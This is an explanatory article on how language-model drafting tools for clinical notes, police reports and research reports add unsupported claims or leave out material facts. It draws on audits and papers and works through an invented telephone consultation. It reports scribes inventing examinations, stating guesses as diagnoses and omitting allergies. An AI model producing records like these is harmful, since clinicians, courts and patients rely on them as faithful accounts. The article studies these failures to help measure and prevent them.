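# Unsupported claims, omissions and source tracing in text written by language models

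## Generated narratives and their sources

A generated narrative is continuous prose in which a language model reports the contents of other material, called the source record. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The source record may be the transcript of a consultation, a patient's chart, camera footage or a set of web pages. Doctors, police officers, lawyers and analysts now use language models to draft documents that they used to write themselves. Most people who read the result never see the source record, so they have little chance of noticing if the narrative includes something the record does not support or omits something it establishes.

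### Clinical notes, police reports and research reports

An ambient scribe is software that transcribes a medical consultation and then uses a language model to draft a clinical record from the transcript. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, explains that transcription requires fidelity to the spoken words, while writing the record requires judgement about what is clinically relevant and what can safely be omitted. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of a scribe used in a heart clinic, cites a rollout in which scribes assisted with more than 300,000 encounters in ten weeks. The clinician corrects and signs the draft and is responsible for it. The note then goes to people who were not at the consultation, such as the next doctor or a pharmacist. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *One note in three*, an audit of three commercial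 scribes, that a later reader treats the examination part of a note as observed fact.

Police forces use similar software on body-camera recordings. The most popular product in the United States is Draft One, from the camera maker Axon. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Axon staff, describes how the company's system works. The officer uploads the footage and can enter the type of incident and the severity of the charge, which Axon keeps out of the drafting step so that the draft does not lean towards a conclusion about the suspect. Speech recognition produces a transcript, and a language model drafts the report from it, putting an INSERT marker wherever the report needs something that the transcript lacks. The officer must edit every marker and sign with a full name before submitting the report. The Electronic Frontier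 Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed out in July 2025 that Draft One uses only the spoken words, not the video. The model therefore receives no record of a gesture that nobody mentions aloud, even if the camera captured it.

Prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges all rely on these reports. In Maricopa County, Arizona, a court commissioner uses the arrest narrative to decide whether there is probable cause to hold someone in jail. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* describes a domestic-disturbance case from November 2026 in which the commissioner found probable cause for the misdemeanour charges but gave the evidence limited weight, because he had so little information about how much of the narrative generative AI had contributed. (He rejected the felony charge for other reasons.)

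To write a research report, the program searches the web or a document store and adds the text it finds to the model's input, along with the user's question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists search, customer support and medical question-answering among its uses. A civil servant preparing a briefing, or a manager choosing a supplier, may read such a report instead of its sources. Those sources are often public, unlike a consultation transcript, but checking all of them would take up most of the time the report saved.

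The source record can itself be a poor account of events. The cardiologists' scribe once heard the heart drug nebivolol as a Dutch phrase meaning that the patient "reports no fun". A model that works faithfully from such a transcript will pass the mistake on. Nor does a good recording hold everything that mattered. "The language model was not there, only the officer was," a police lawyer told a conference of chiefs in 2026, according to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*

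### How a model writes from documents

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the supplied documents, the instructions and the words it has already written. The program picks a token, usually one of the likeliest, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, write the process as a product of these probabilities:

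p_θ(Y | C ⊕ X) = ∏ₜ p_θ(yₜ | C ⊕ X, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

C is the supplied material, X is the instruction or question, and ⊕ joins the two. Y is the whole response, and yₜ is its token at position t. The model's weights, θ, are the numbers set during training, and they hold whatever the model learned from its training text.

Both the transcript, through C, and the training, through θ, affect the probability of every token. When a model writes "left forearm", the transcript has made "left" much more likely than "right". When it writes "Examination shows", the influence may come mainly from the weights, since so many notes about rashes go on to describe what the doctor saw. Those two words then become part of the input, and the most likely continuation is an examination finding. The model gives each candidate token a single probability, and neither that number nor the finished sentence shows how much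 the transcript contributed.

Language models do not always follow the documents they are given. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts that contradicted what they had learned, for instance by stating that London is the capital of Poland and then asking for Poland's capital. On questions about capitals, the models gave the memorised answer 30 per cent of the time on average, and larger models tended to do so more often. Rewording the question could change the rate by as much as 80 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or 95 according to its results. The 30 per cent figure is a poor guide to how scribes would perform, because a false statement about a capital city is very different from a consultation transcript and none of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. The sensitivity to wording is more worrying, because it means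 that a buyer cannot rely on a single test to establish how closely a model follows its documents.

An unrelated passage placed before a question can also lead a model to disregard the answer it learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment on six models in which this happened in over 60 per cent of cases. The paper also describes how attention heads, the network components that carry material forward from earlier text, can fail to retain it, and how feed-forward layers can overwrite the supplied text with trained knowledge.

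When a document agrees with what a model learned in training, the model produces the same words whichever source it uses. Yu and colleagues call this the attribution blind spot. They gave nine models Wikipedia passages, half of them old enough to have been in the training data, and tried to tell the old passages from the new. Standard measures based on how predictable each passage was to the model did little better than guessing (0.55 to 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). Comparing the model's internal states with and without the passage scored 0.71 to 0.95. The result shows that earlier exposure leaves a trace in the model's computation but, as the researchers stress, not which source the model used for a particular sentence.

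Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's internal activations show if it recalled a name or read it in a passage. They deleted the name from a Wikipedia passage if the model already knew it, and left it in if the model did not. A simple classifier trained on the activations could tell recall from reading with a score of up to 0.96 out of 1, while classifiers that saw only the passages scored between 0.65 and 0.67. So a usable signal exists, at least in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and for answers that consist of one name, but it is not available to a clinician or judge who receives only the finished text.

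Another way to find the source of an answer is to ask the model. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had four models answer a factual question with a document in view. They then removed or replaced the document in the model's working memory and asked where the answer had come from. This never changed the reply. When they swapped in the internal state left by the same question and answer in a run with a different document, the reply followed the swapped state in every case they counted. The model's account of its source therefore depends on a trace of the earlier computation rather than on rereading the document. The experiment does not establish whether such accounts are generally accurate.

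### Errors of commission and errors of omission

A claim is a single statement in the narrative that a reader can check on its own, and one sentence often holds several. A claim is supported if a careful reader of the source record would agree that the record contains it or clearly implies it. Support depends only on the record, so a true claim is unsupported if the record gives no grounds for it, and a supported claim can be false if someone in the consultation was mistaken. The common word "hallucination" blurs the distinction between support and truth. Brink and colleagues use it both for answers that misuse the supplied text and for answers that repeat an error from training.

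An error of commission is wrong or invented content in a text. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by Australian journalists on a trial of Draft One. According to the draft, a person with a hidden firearm had earlier threatened a woman's life, but in the footage she had told police that there were no threats. A less blatant error of commission is the unsupported inference, a conclusion that the model draws but presents as if it were in the source record.

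An omission is a fact that the source record establishes and the text leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) defines an omission in a clinical note as "information the encounter established that the note fails to record". Any useful note leaves out most of a conversation, so most omissions do no harm. Only material omissions, which would change what a reader concludes or does, count as errors.

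Some mistakes are both commissions and omissions. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a study of simulated medication histories, a scribe recorded a patient's allergy to prawns as "nil known". The researchers counted this as commission because the entry is wrong, but the note also omits the allergy. Auditors of medical scribes often use a finer scheme, as Fox and colleagues do in their audit. It divides commission into additions and wrong output, leaves omission unchanged, and adds a class for irrelevant or misplaced text.

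### An invented telephone consultation

The following consultation and note are invented. The source record is the transcript of a call between a patient and a clinician, and it establishes ten facts:

- F1: The contact is by telephone.
- F2: The patient has had a rash on the left forearm for three days.
- F3: The rash itches.
- F4: The patient thinks that a new washing powder may be the cause.
- F5: The patient started amoxicillin, an antibiotic, five days ago.
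- F6: The patient may have reacted to penicillin as a child.
- F7: The patient has no fever.
- F8: The patient is not breathless.
- F9: The clinician says that she cannot examine the patient.
- F10: The clinician advises the patient to call back if breathless or if the lips swell.

From this record a model writes a note of five sentences:

- S1: Three-day history of an itchy rash on the left forearm.
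- S2: Examination shows a raised red rash.
- S3: Caused by new washing powder.
- S4: No fever or breathlessness.
- S5: Told to call back if breathless or if the lips swell.

The note reads well and follows the order a clinician expects, from the complaint to the examination, the cause, the absent warning signs and the advice. Three of its sentences are sound: F2 and F3 support S1, F7 and F8 support S4, and F10 supports S5.

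S2 is invented. It makes two unsupported claims, that an examination took place and that it found a raised, red rash. The clinician could not examine the patient, and although the rash may well be raised and red, nobody on the call described it that way. Fox and colleagues found a very similar error in a commercial product. During one telephone consultation, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the scribe's note included a physical-examination section describing the rash. The scribes in that audit had typically rewritten the patient's own account as the clinician's observation. S2 goes further, since the patient gave no such description.

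In the transcript, the patient suggests the washing powder but is unsure. S3 leaves out both the doubt and the fact that the idea was the patient's, so it reads like the clinician's diagnosis. Notes can also record plans as completed actions and options as decisions. In the scribe audit, a heart tracing that reception had yet to arrange was recorded as done that day, and a choice between two antibiotics was recorded as two prescriptions.

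The note omits F5 and F6, the facts a second clinician would most want. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, and the rash began about two days after the first dose in a patient who may have reacted to penicillin before. A reader who had both facts would have to consider a drug reaction and ask whether the patient should take the next tablet. The note gives no reason to ask, and S3 offers another explanation that seems conclusive. Missing or wrong allergy and medication details were the largest group of errors that Fox and colleagues found. In one case the clinician had asked about allergies and the patient had answered, yet the note recorded a new prescription and no allergy status.

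The note also omits F1 and F9, the two facts that would expose the invented examination. A reader who saw "telephone consultation" at the top of the page could at least question whether anyone had looked at the patient's arm. If the note did not contain S2, these omissions might not matter much.

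## When a source supports a sentence

Two sentences in the invented note are unsupported on almost any reading of the transcript, since nobody examined the rash or established its cause. Many sentences are harder to judge, because a scribe may turn a patient's words into medical terms, work out a date, or name the illness that the symptoms suggest. A checker then has to decide how much of this the transcript supports, and two checkers who decide differently can report very different error rates for the same notes.

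### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a single test for summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of tables. They call a sentence that passes it "attributable to identified sources". In their notation s is the sentence, t is the time at which it is to be understood, and P is a set of passages from some larger collection. The sentence passes if two conditions hold:

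1. The system supplies P along with s.
2. A generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the statement "According to P, s", with s interpreted relative to t.

The main example uses a Wikipedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968). The paragraph does not mention his age in 1968, but a hearer can work it out and would agree that, according to the paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album appeared.

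The test needs a sentence that makes sense by itself once the time is known. "He was 25 years old" does not, so Rashkin and colleagues replace such a sentence with its explicature, a fuller version that spells out what it means in context. Clinical notes constantly need this treatment because they consist largely of fragments. For example, "No fever or breathlessness" becomes "The patient had no fever and was not breathless on the day of the call". The meaning also depends on the time. When a patient in the scribe audit by Fox and colleagues said that a pain had "started yesterday", one product counted back from the day the researchers ran the test and wrote "beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026".

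The generic hearer is an idealisation, since real hearers know different things. Rashkin and colleagues give the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. These figures support a total of 558 minutes only for someone who knows that the trilogy consists of those films and assumes that every figure refers to the cinema version. Similarly, a cardiologist will infer more from a consultation than a receptionist would. The definition specifies what to ask the hearer, but not which hearer to choose or what level of confidence to require.

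### Entailment and contradiction

A stricter definition comes from logic, where a source entails a sentence if the sentence cannot be false while the source is true. Researchers who classify hallucinations have mostly relied on this idea, often without stating it. An influential 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. In the invented sentence "Examination shows a raised red rash", the examination is an intrinsic hallucination and the description of the rash is an extrinsic one.

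Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, objects that this split puts different faults together and has no place for omissions. Suppose the source establishes that x is an Italian restaurant with low prices. The output "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" adds one detail to a complete account. "x is a veggie restaurant" adds the same detail and drops everything else, yet both count as extrinsic. A rival scheme by Dušek and Kasner does cover omission, by asking whether the text also entails the source. But it gives "x is a veggie restaurant" the same verdict as "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant", which contradicts the source. Van Deemter combines the two schemes:

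| Source entails text | Text entails source | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Well matched | x is an affordable Italian restaurant |
| Yes | No | Text too weak | x is an Italian restaurant |
| No | Yes | Text too strong | x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant |
| No | No | Independent | x is a veggie restaurant |
| No | No | Contradictory | x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant |

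Only the first column is about support. The second is about completeness, and no summary could pass that test as written, because summaries leave things out on purpose.

Entailment works well as a test when the source lists three properties of a restaurant, but less well for ordinary prose. For example, it is unclear whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22 degrees, and van Deemter doubts that automatic methods can handle such vagueness. He also describes a pilot study of advertisements in which some texts contained information that was missing from the input but that a reader could infer from it with high probability. He leaves open whether these are hallucinations, and much of the argument about error rates in clinical notes depends on that question.

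### Quotation, compression and inference

*TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for tracing text to its sources, distinguishes three relations between a supported sentence and its source. In quotation, the sentence copies all or part of a source sentence. In compression, it paraphrases or summarises one or more source sentences. In inference, it follows from them by reasoning. A fourth label, "others", covers cases such as negation and contradiction.

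The invented call can illustrate each. The advice to call back "if breathless or if the lips swell" is a quotation. "Three-day history of an itchy rash on the left forearm" compresses two facts into one sentence. If the note had recorded that the rash began about two days after the first dose of amoxicillin, that would be an inference, because the patient said only when the rash and the amoxicillin each started. A reader can check a quotation by searching for the words, but has to repeat the reasoning to check an inference.

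Zhu and colleagues took answers and summaries in English and Chinese from three existing datasets. For each sentence, three search methods each proposed ten possible source sentences, and the researchers kept those that at least two methods had found. OpenAI's GPT-4o then picked out the real sources and labelled the relations. Eight graduate students checked its work against the documents and added sources it had missed, spending about 510 hours on 5,199 sentences. More than one student checked a tenth of the examples. Their agreement on which sentences were the sources ranged from 0.60 to 0.74, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the type of relation was lower, from 0.49 to 0.62, and the students often disagreed about whether a sentence summarised its source or went beyond it.

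The researchers then tested eleven models, first with the documents alone and then with a shortlist of likely source sentences. The overall score, out of 100, combines finding the sources with labelling the relations. GPT-4o scored highest without a shortlist, at 44.9. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest with one, at 51.2, up from 9.6 without it. Labelling scores were lower than those for finding sources. Averaged over sentences, Gemini scored about 65 for finding sources and 39 for labelling them. Even with a shortlist, GPT-4o correctly labelled only 299 of 672 inferences and labelled 311 of the others as compression, so a reader relying on its labels would have mistaken many conclusions for summaries.

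All these models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. But even a good score would show only that a model can describe the link between a sentence and its source. The test does not measure whether a model notices when there is no link, because its texts come from existing datasets and, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, contain no hallucinations.

### A guess, an opinion and an examination

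The invented note fails the test because it leaves out the patient's uncertainty about the washing powder. A hearer would agree that, according to the transcript, the patient suspects the powder, but not that the powder caused the rash. A text can also leave out a speaker's change of mind. In a consultation that Fox and colleagues used, the clinician proposed a thumb splint but immediately decided on a wrist brace instead. Two products recorded the splint as treatment given. The transcript does mention the splint, so finding a sentence's words in the source is not enough to show that the source supports the sentence.

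Opinions raise a different problem when the text omits who held them. Suppose a company's lawyers argue in a brief that a new law is unconstitutional, and a research report drawn from the case file states that the law is unconstitutional. If P is the brief, the sentence passes the test, because the brief says the same thing. If P is a judgment that describes the argument and rejects it, the sentence fails. Even when the sentence passes, the report's reader doesn't see the words "According to the company's brief" and takes one side's argument for settled law. The title of *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of language models' overconfidence when they answer questions from documents, describes such a sentence well. The sensible remedy is to treat the speaker as part of the claim whenever the source presents something as a person's view.

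A claim can also include how somebody came to know something. Suppose the patient on the telephone had described the rash as raised and red. "Patient reports a raised red rash" would then have been supported, but "Examination shows a raised red rash" would still have been unsupported, because the next doctor would take it to mean that a clinician had looked at the rash. Fox and colleagues verified 42 findings of this kind in notes from ten consultations, and they estimate that these represent about 13 distinct errors. They could not calculate a rate, because they could not reliably tell from their material which other consultations had been remote. In a related case, the scribe listed a temperature that the patient had taken at home among the clinician's measurements and changed it from 37°C to 13.7°C.

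### The census of three clinical scribes

These cases come from the most detailed public count of such errors, which the researchers call a census. Fox and colleagues did the count in August 2026 at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI systems. None of the three scribes was Composo's, and the researchers used no Composo product in the measurements, but a high error rate is good for the company's business. They published their prompts, the verdicts and the transcript evidence for every finding, but not the names of the scribes or the full text of the notes.

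The researchers ran 142 consultations through the scribes: 57 recorded British primary-care consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 simulated American outpatient encounters, and 40 scenarios the researchers wrote. Scribe A received the transcripts and wrote two versions of each note, while Scribes B and C listened to replayed audio. Two of the scribes were each missing one consultation, so there were 565 notes in total. No scribe had access to a patient record.

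Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, read each note twelve times, looking for one known type of error in each of eleven passes and for anything else in the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute these using the full note and transcript, and GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed. This left 618 findings. Because several passes could find the same mistake, the researchers estimate that the findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors.

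At least one verified failure appeared in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 27.0 to 35.6). Some of these failures might not occur in a clinic where the scribe has access to the patient's record. For example, when the patient's name was inaudible in a recording, one product called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Excluding invented names and sexes lowers the figure to 27.3 per cent, and also excluding invented dates lowers it to 24.8 per cent.

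Wrong statements made up 33.5 per cent of the findings, additions 29.3 per cent and omissions 23.1 per cent. The rest were misplaced text or did not fit any class. Omissions made up a much smaller share than in other scribe audits. Two groups of findings, 46 in total and drawn from all three products, concerned plans or options recorded as done or decided. The models graded 44 of them critical, meaning that the error could plausibly change treatment or affect safety.

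Failures appeared in 21.3 per cent of Scribe A's notes, 40.4 per cent of Scribe B's and 42.3 per cent of Scribe C's. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products on these figures, since Scribe A worked from transcripts and the others from audio. The overall rate also depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4 per cent for the British recordings but between 13 and 19 per cent for the researchers' own scenarios. No clinician wrote notes for the same consultations, so the census cannot show whether the scribes did worse than a doctor would have. Fox and colleagues cite another vendor's study, in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31 per cent of the AI notes and 20 per cent of the physicians' notes.

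Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the models had verified and which they had rejected. A physician who co-wrote the study upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and a clinician with no other part in the study upheld 12 of 12. Both also upheld every rejected finding they saw, 13 in all. Either the models had rejected many real errors or clinicians tend to agree when someone points out a fault, but the samples are too small to tell which.

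### How the review standard changes the count

Fox and colleagues then measured how much of their result depended on the instructions they had given the reviewing models. They had Claude Opus 5 judge all 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes under two different instructions, with the same settings and evidence each time.

Under the strict instruction, the model had to refute a candidate if it could defend the note at all, and to refute when in doubt. The listed grounds for refuting included paraphrase, normal documentation habits, "justified clinical inference" and lack of clinical importance. Under the lenient instruction, the model had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the point corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. "Strict" refers to the standard an accusation must meet, so the lenient reviewer finds more wrong with the scribe.

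The model upheld 9.3 per cent of the candidate errors under the strict instruction and 79.0 per cent under the lenient one. It changed its verdict on 902 candidates, always from rejecting the error to accepting it. The share of notes with at least one upheld error rose from 27.8 to 96.5 per cent. The choice of model had a smaller effect. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone upheld 17.8 per cent of candidates and flagged 54.8 per cent of the notes. Adding the second model and the tiebreaker to Claude Opus 5 changed the share of upheld candidates by only one percentage point.

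So the headline figure of 31.3 per cent describes the scribes as judged by a reviewer looking for reasons to clear them. The 79.0 per cent figure is no closer to a true rate, because it is a share of candidates that another pass had already flagged as suspicious, and it rests on one reply per candidate from one model. The researchers also had no independent answer key for choosing between the two standards. The two instructions differ in several ways, including how much doubt the reviewer can have and still confirm a candidate, and how serious an error must be to count. The experiment therefore shows that wording can multiply a count by more than eight, but not how much of the increase comes from different views of what counts as support.

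The strict standard lowers some counts more than others. Across the whole census, the reviewers upheld 32.2 per cent of the candidates about wrong doses or measurements, which anyone can settle by comparing two numbers. They upheld only 4.5 per cent of those about plans or possibilities written as done or definite, which require judging how firmly the clinician spoke. This second kind of fault is therefore among those the census is most likely to undercount.

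### Whether reasonable inference counts as support

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing inference on its own. The researchers, who work for the clinical documentation software company Augnito, had a language model write notes for 100 anonymised consultations. They then ran two versions of a judge model, which extracts claims from a note and compares them with the transcript. The first version marked every claim that the transcript did not state directly as a hallucination. The second also accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names, standard summary phrases and any "medically reasonable inference". The average hallucination rate was 35.2 per cent with the first version and 9.1 per cent with the second, which was close to the 10.4 per cent that human annotators found.

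Part of that nearly fourfold drop has little to do with inference. The first judge had objected to "emesis" for vomiting, and to the generic name lisinopril where the patient had used the brand name Zestril. Few clinicians would call those errors. Vachhani and colleagues also gave the second judge a medical reference database and told it to look for evidence in every part of the note, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Two average rates can match even if the judge and the annotators objected to different claims.

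The case for counting reasonable inference as support is still serious. A clinical note is meant to interpret a conversation. When a patient with a penicillin allergy may need antibiotics for a stomach infection, a note that specifies a non-penicillin treatment draws a conclusion that protects the patient. If every such conclusion counts as an error, developers may train their models to stop drawing them, and the notes will stay closer to the transcript but be less useful and perhaps less safe. Inflated error rates could also lead a hospital to reject a good product.

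In the consultation printed in the same paper, a man who has taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months describes burning stomach pain. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach and orders a test for the bacterium that can cause ulcers, but never names a diagnosis. Asked whether it is serious, the doctor says they will need to do some tests. The note's assessment begins "Peptic ulcer disease", and the second judge accepts this as a valid inference. But the example in Vachhani and colleagues' own definition of acceptable inference is "Likely PUD", short for peptic ulcer disease. The note omits "likely" and so presents as settled a diagnosis the doctor was still investigating.

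The judge also accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" as the usual summary for a patient with normal vital signs, although the transcript contains no vital signs. It accepted a plan to consider referral to a specialist because guidelines recommend one, although the doctor had not mentioned it. The note also records fifteen years of smoking as a "15 pack-year history", which looks like a translation into medical language. But a pack-year means smoking a pack a day for a year, and the patient never said how much he smoked.

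These inferences may all be medically sensible, but a later reader will take them for things that the doctor concluded, observed or planned. Australia's rules for medical devices reflect this difference, according to Fox and colleagues. The rules apply to a scribe that generates a diagnosis or recommendation the clinician did not state, but not to software that only transcribes consultations. Fox and colleagues do not take a side on the right standard, but they argue that nobody can interpret an error rate without knowing the instructions behind it.

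The narrower view of support is safer for a document that someone else will rely on. Synonyms, generic drug names and simple sums should count as supported because the source leaves no reasonable alternative, but a probable diagnosis should not, because other diagnoses remain possible. A scribe can still offer one if the note marks it as a suggestion. For example, "Possible peptic ulcer disease, not stated in the consultation" keeps the useful inference and lets the doctor decide whether to sign it.

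## What counts as an omission

A checker can judge whether a sentence has support by starting from the text and looking for grounds in the source record, but judging omissions requires starting from the record. The record nearly always holds more than a summary should, so leaving something out is not always a fault. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had two OpenAI models summarise doctors' notes on 100 emergency visits. A typical note ran to about 800 words, and a typical summary by GPT-4 ran to 235, about 70 per cent shorter.

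### Record, purpose and reader

A blank in a note is an omission only if the source record contains the missing information. If a clinician never asks about allergies, a note with no allergy status leaves nothing out, although the clinician may have made a mistake. If the clinician asks and the patient answers, the same blank is an omission. Someone who sees only the note cannot tell which happened.

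Whether an omission matters depends on what the text is for. The invented telephone call about a rash could lead to a note for the patient's file and a letter to the patient's employer. The antibiotic belongs in the note, but mentioning it in the letter would reveal private information. An instruction to stay off work matters more in the letter than in the note. Some notes in the scribe audit by Fox and colleagues left out what the clinician had said about work, and the reviewing models rated only 3 of the 16 findings in this group as highly important. That rating seems fair for the next doctor to treat the patient, but not for someone who has to write the sick note.

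Readers also differ in what other information they have. If the note omits amoxicillin, a doctor with the patient's prescription list open loses little, but an out-of-hours doctor who has only the note misses perhaps the most useful fact in the call.

A fact is therefore a material omission, for a given reader and purpose, if:

1. the source record establishes the fact;
2. the text neither reports it nor clearly implies it; and
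3. the reader, using the text for that purpose, would conclude or do something different if the text also reported it.

Deciding what the reader would have done differently requires knowledge of the reader's job, which logic cannot provide. As van Deemter points out, a logical test can show that information is missing but not how much, and deciding whether an error is medically significant requires further distinctions specific to medicine.

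### Coverage

Coverage measures how much of the record a text reports. A checker lists the n relevant facts and sets r to 1 for each fact that the text reports and to 0 for each that it does not:

coverage = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

If some facts matter more than others, the checker gives each one a weight, w:

weighted coverage = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose that someone repairs the invented note by deleting the examination (S2) and turning the stated cause (S3) back into the patient's guess:

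- Three-day history of an itchy rash on the left forearm.
- Patient thinks new washing powder may be the cause.
- No fever or breathlessness.
- Told to call back if breathless or if the lips swell.

The transcript now supports every sentence in the note. The note reports six of the ten facts: the rash (F2), the itch (F3), the patient's guess (F4), the two absent symptoms (F7 and F8) and the advice (F10). It leaves out the telephone (F1), the amoxicillin (F5), the possible childhood reaction to penicillin (F6) and the clinician's remark that she could not examine the patient (F9). Plain coverage is therefore 6/10. Suppose F5, F6 and F10, which bear most directly on the patient's safety, each have a weight of 3, and the other seven facts each have a weight of 1. The weights of all ten facts add up to 16 and those of the reported facts add up to 5 + 3 = 8, so weighted coverage is 8/16.

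The weights matter when the clinician has room for two more facts. Adding F1 and F9 would raise plain coverage to 8/10 and weighted coverage to 10/16. Adding F5 and F6 would also raise plain coverage to 8/10, but weighted coverage would rise to 14/16.

Both scores depend on choices the checker makes before reading the note. If the checker merges the rash and the itch into one fact, and the two absent symptoms into another, the list has eight facts and the same note scores 4/8. The formula also credits each fact separately, so F6 adds the same 3 points whether or not the note includes the fact that the patient is now taking a penicillin, although a reader needs both facts to see the danger. A note that reproduced the whole transcript would get full marks, so coverage means little without a limit on length.

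### What a reader infers from silence

A doctor who reads the repaired note will probably conclude that the patient had not started a new medicine. No sentence in the note is false, so the false belief must come from what the note leaves out. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard explanation of such inferences in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). People assume that a speaker is cooperating and will give as much information as the purpose requires, so they draw conclusions from what the speaker did not mention. Grice called these conclusions implicatures. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student seeking a philosophy post and praises only the student's English and attendance. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy.

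The doctor's reasoning about the rash might run like this:

1. A note about a new rash should record anything the patient mentioned that might explain it.
2. A drug started shortly before the rash might explain it.
3. So if the patient had mentioned such a drug, the note would record it.
4. The note records no drug.
5. So the patient did not mention one.

Step 3 depends on the assumption that whoever wrote the note did what step 1 requires. That assumption is false here, but the rest of the note makes it easy to believe. The patient's guess about washing powder suggests that somebody recorded the possible causes, and "No fever or breathlessness" suggests careful questioning.

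Medical phrasing can imply more than was said. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician describes asking whether a patient could hear any voices, which the scribe recorded as "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician was pleased with the translation, but the researchers cautioned that the phrase may lead a reader to think the clinician explicitly assessed the symptom when the question took another form or was never asked.

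Van Deemter takes two more precise definitions from a logical account of lying by Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2010). Let Cq mean that the speaker communicates q to the hearer, and B( ) that the hearer believes what is in the brackets. A speaker withholds information when

¬Cq ∧ B(q → Cq) ∧ q

A statement q is omitted when q is true, the speaker does not communicate it, and the hearer believes that the speaker would have communicated it if it were true. Van Deemter's example is a weather forecast that does not mention a hurricane, which then arrives. In the repaired note, q is the fact that the patient has just started amoxicillin.

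A half-truth needs a true statement, p, and a false one, r:

Cp ∧ ¬Cr ∧ B(p → r) ∧ p ∧ ¬r

In a half-truth, the speaker communicates only p, but the hearer believes that r follows from it. Sakama and his co-authors imagine a man who boasts of a permanent job without mentioning that his employer is almost bankrupt. In the note, p is that the patient suspects the washing powder, and r is that nothing else in the call could explain the rash. A liar asserts something he believes to be false, but everything asserted in a half-truth is true, so checking each sentence against the transcript will never expose it.

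A speaker can also cancel an implicature, as Grice observed. If the note ended with "Medicines and allergies not recorded here", the doctor would have no reason to conclude there were none and would know what to ask. Coverage would still be 6/10, because the extra line reports none of the ten facts, but the note would be much less misleading.

### Whether an unintended omission can conceal

In the invented case, nobody wanted the next doctor to miss the amoxicillin. Some people would still say that the note conceals it, and others would object that concealment has to be deliberate. The objection runs as follows:

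1. To conceal a fact from someone is to act, or keep silent, in order to stop that person learning it.
2. Nobody can do something in order to bring about a result without intending that result.
3. Neither the clinician, the scribe's maker nor the model intended the next doctor to miss the amoxicillin.
4. So nobody concealed it.

The opposing argument starts from the reader:

1. A text conceals a fact if it leaves the fact out and gives its reader good reason to believe that there is no such fact.
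2. The note leaves out the amoxicillin, and a doctor who reads it has good reason to believe that the patient mentioned no new drug.
3. So the note conceals the amoxicillin, whatever anyone intended.

Both arguments are valid, but they rely on different meanings of "conceal". Ordinary English allows either meaning, since a thief can conceal a key and snow can conceal a step. Van Deemter's conditions for withholding information also don't mention the speaker's intentions. The reader-based definition includes the words "good reason" so that a reader with strange expectations can't turn any summary into a concealment. A doctor may fairly expect a note about a rash to mention a new drug, but not the patient's holiday plans.

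The claim that nobody intended an omission can also become harder to defend over time. One product in the scribe audit repeatedly left out diagnoses that the clinician had stated aloud. The reviewers verified 53 such findings, which came from both of that product's note templates and from neither of the other products. Fox and colleagues attribute them to the product's note format. The company may never have meant to hide a diagnosis. If it learned of the pattern and kept the format, it would be knowingly accepting the omissions, which is still different from intending them. A missing line in a note is not evidence that the model had any aim.

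It seems best to keep both ideas of concealment under separate names. Unintended concealment is a material omission that gives the reader good reason to think there is nothing to find. Intended concealment also requires someone who wanted that result. Both put the patient in equal danger, so the note needs correcting in either case. The difference matters for blame and prevention, because a hospital that looks only for bad motives will miss most of what its scribe leaves out.

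### Omissions by design

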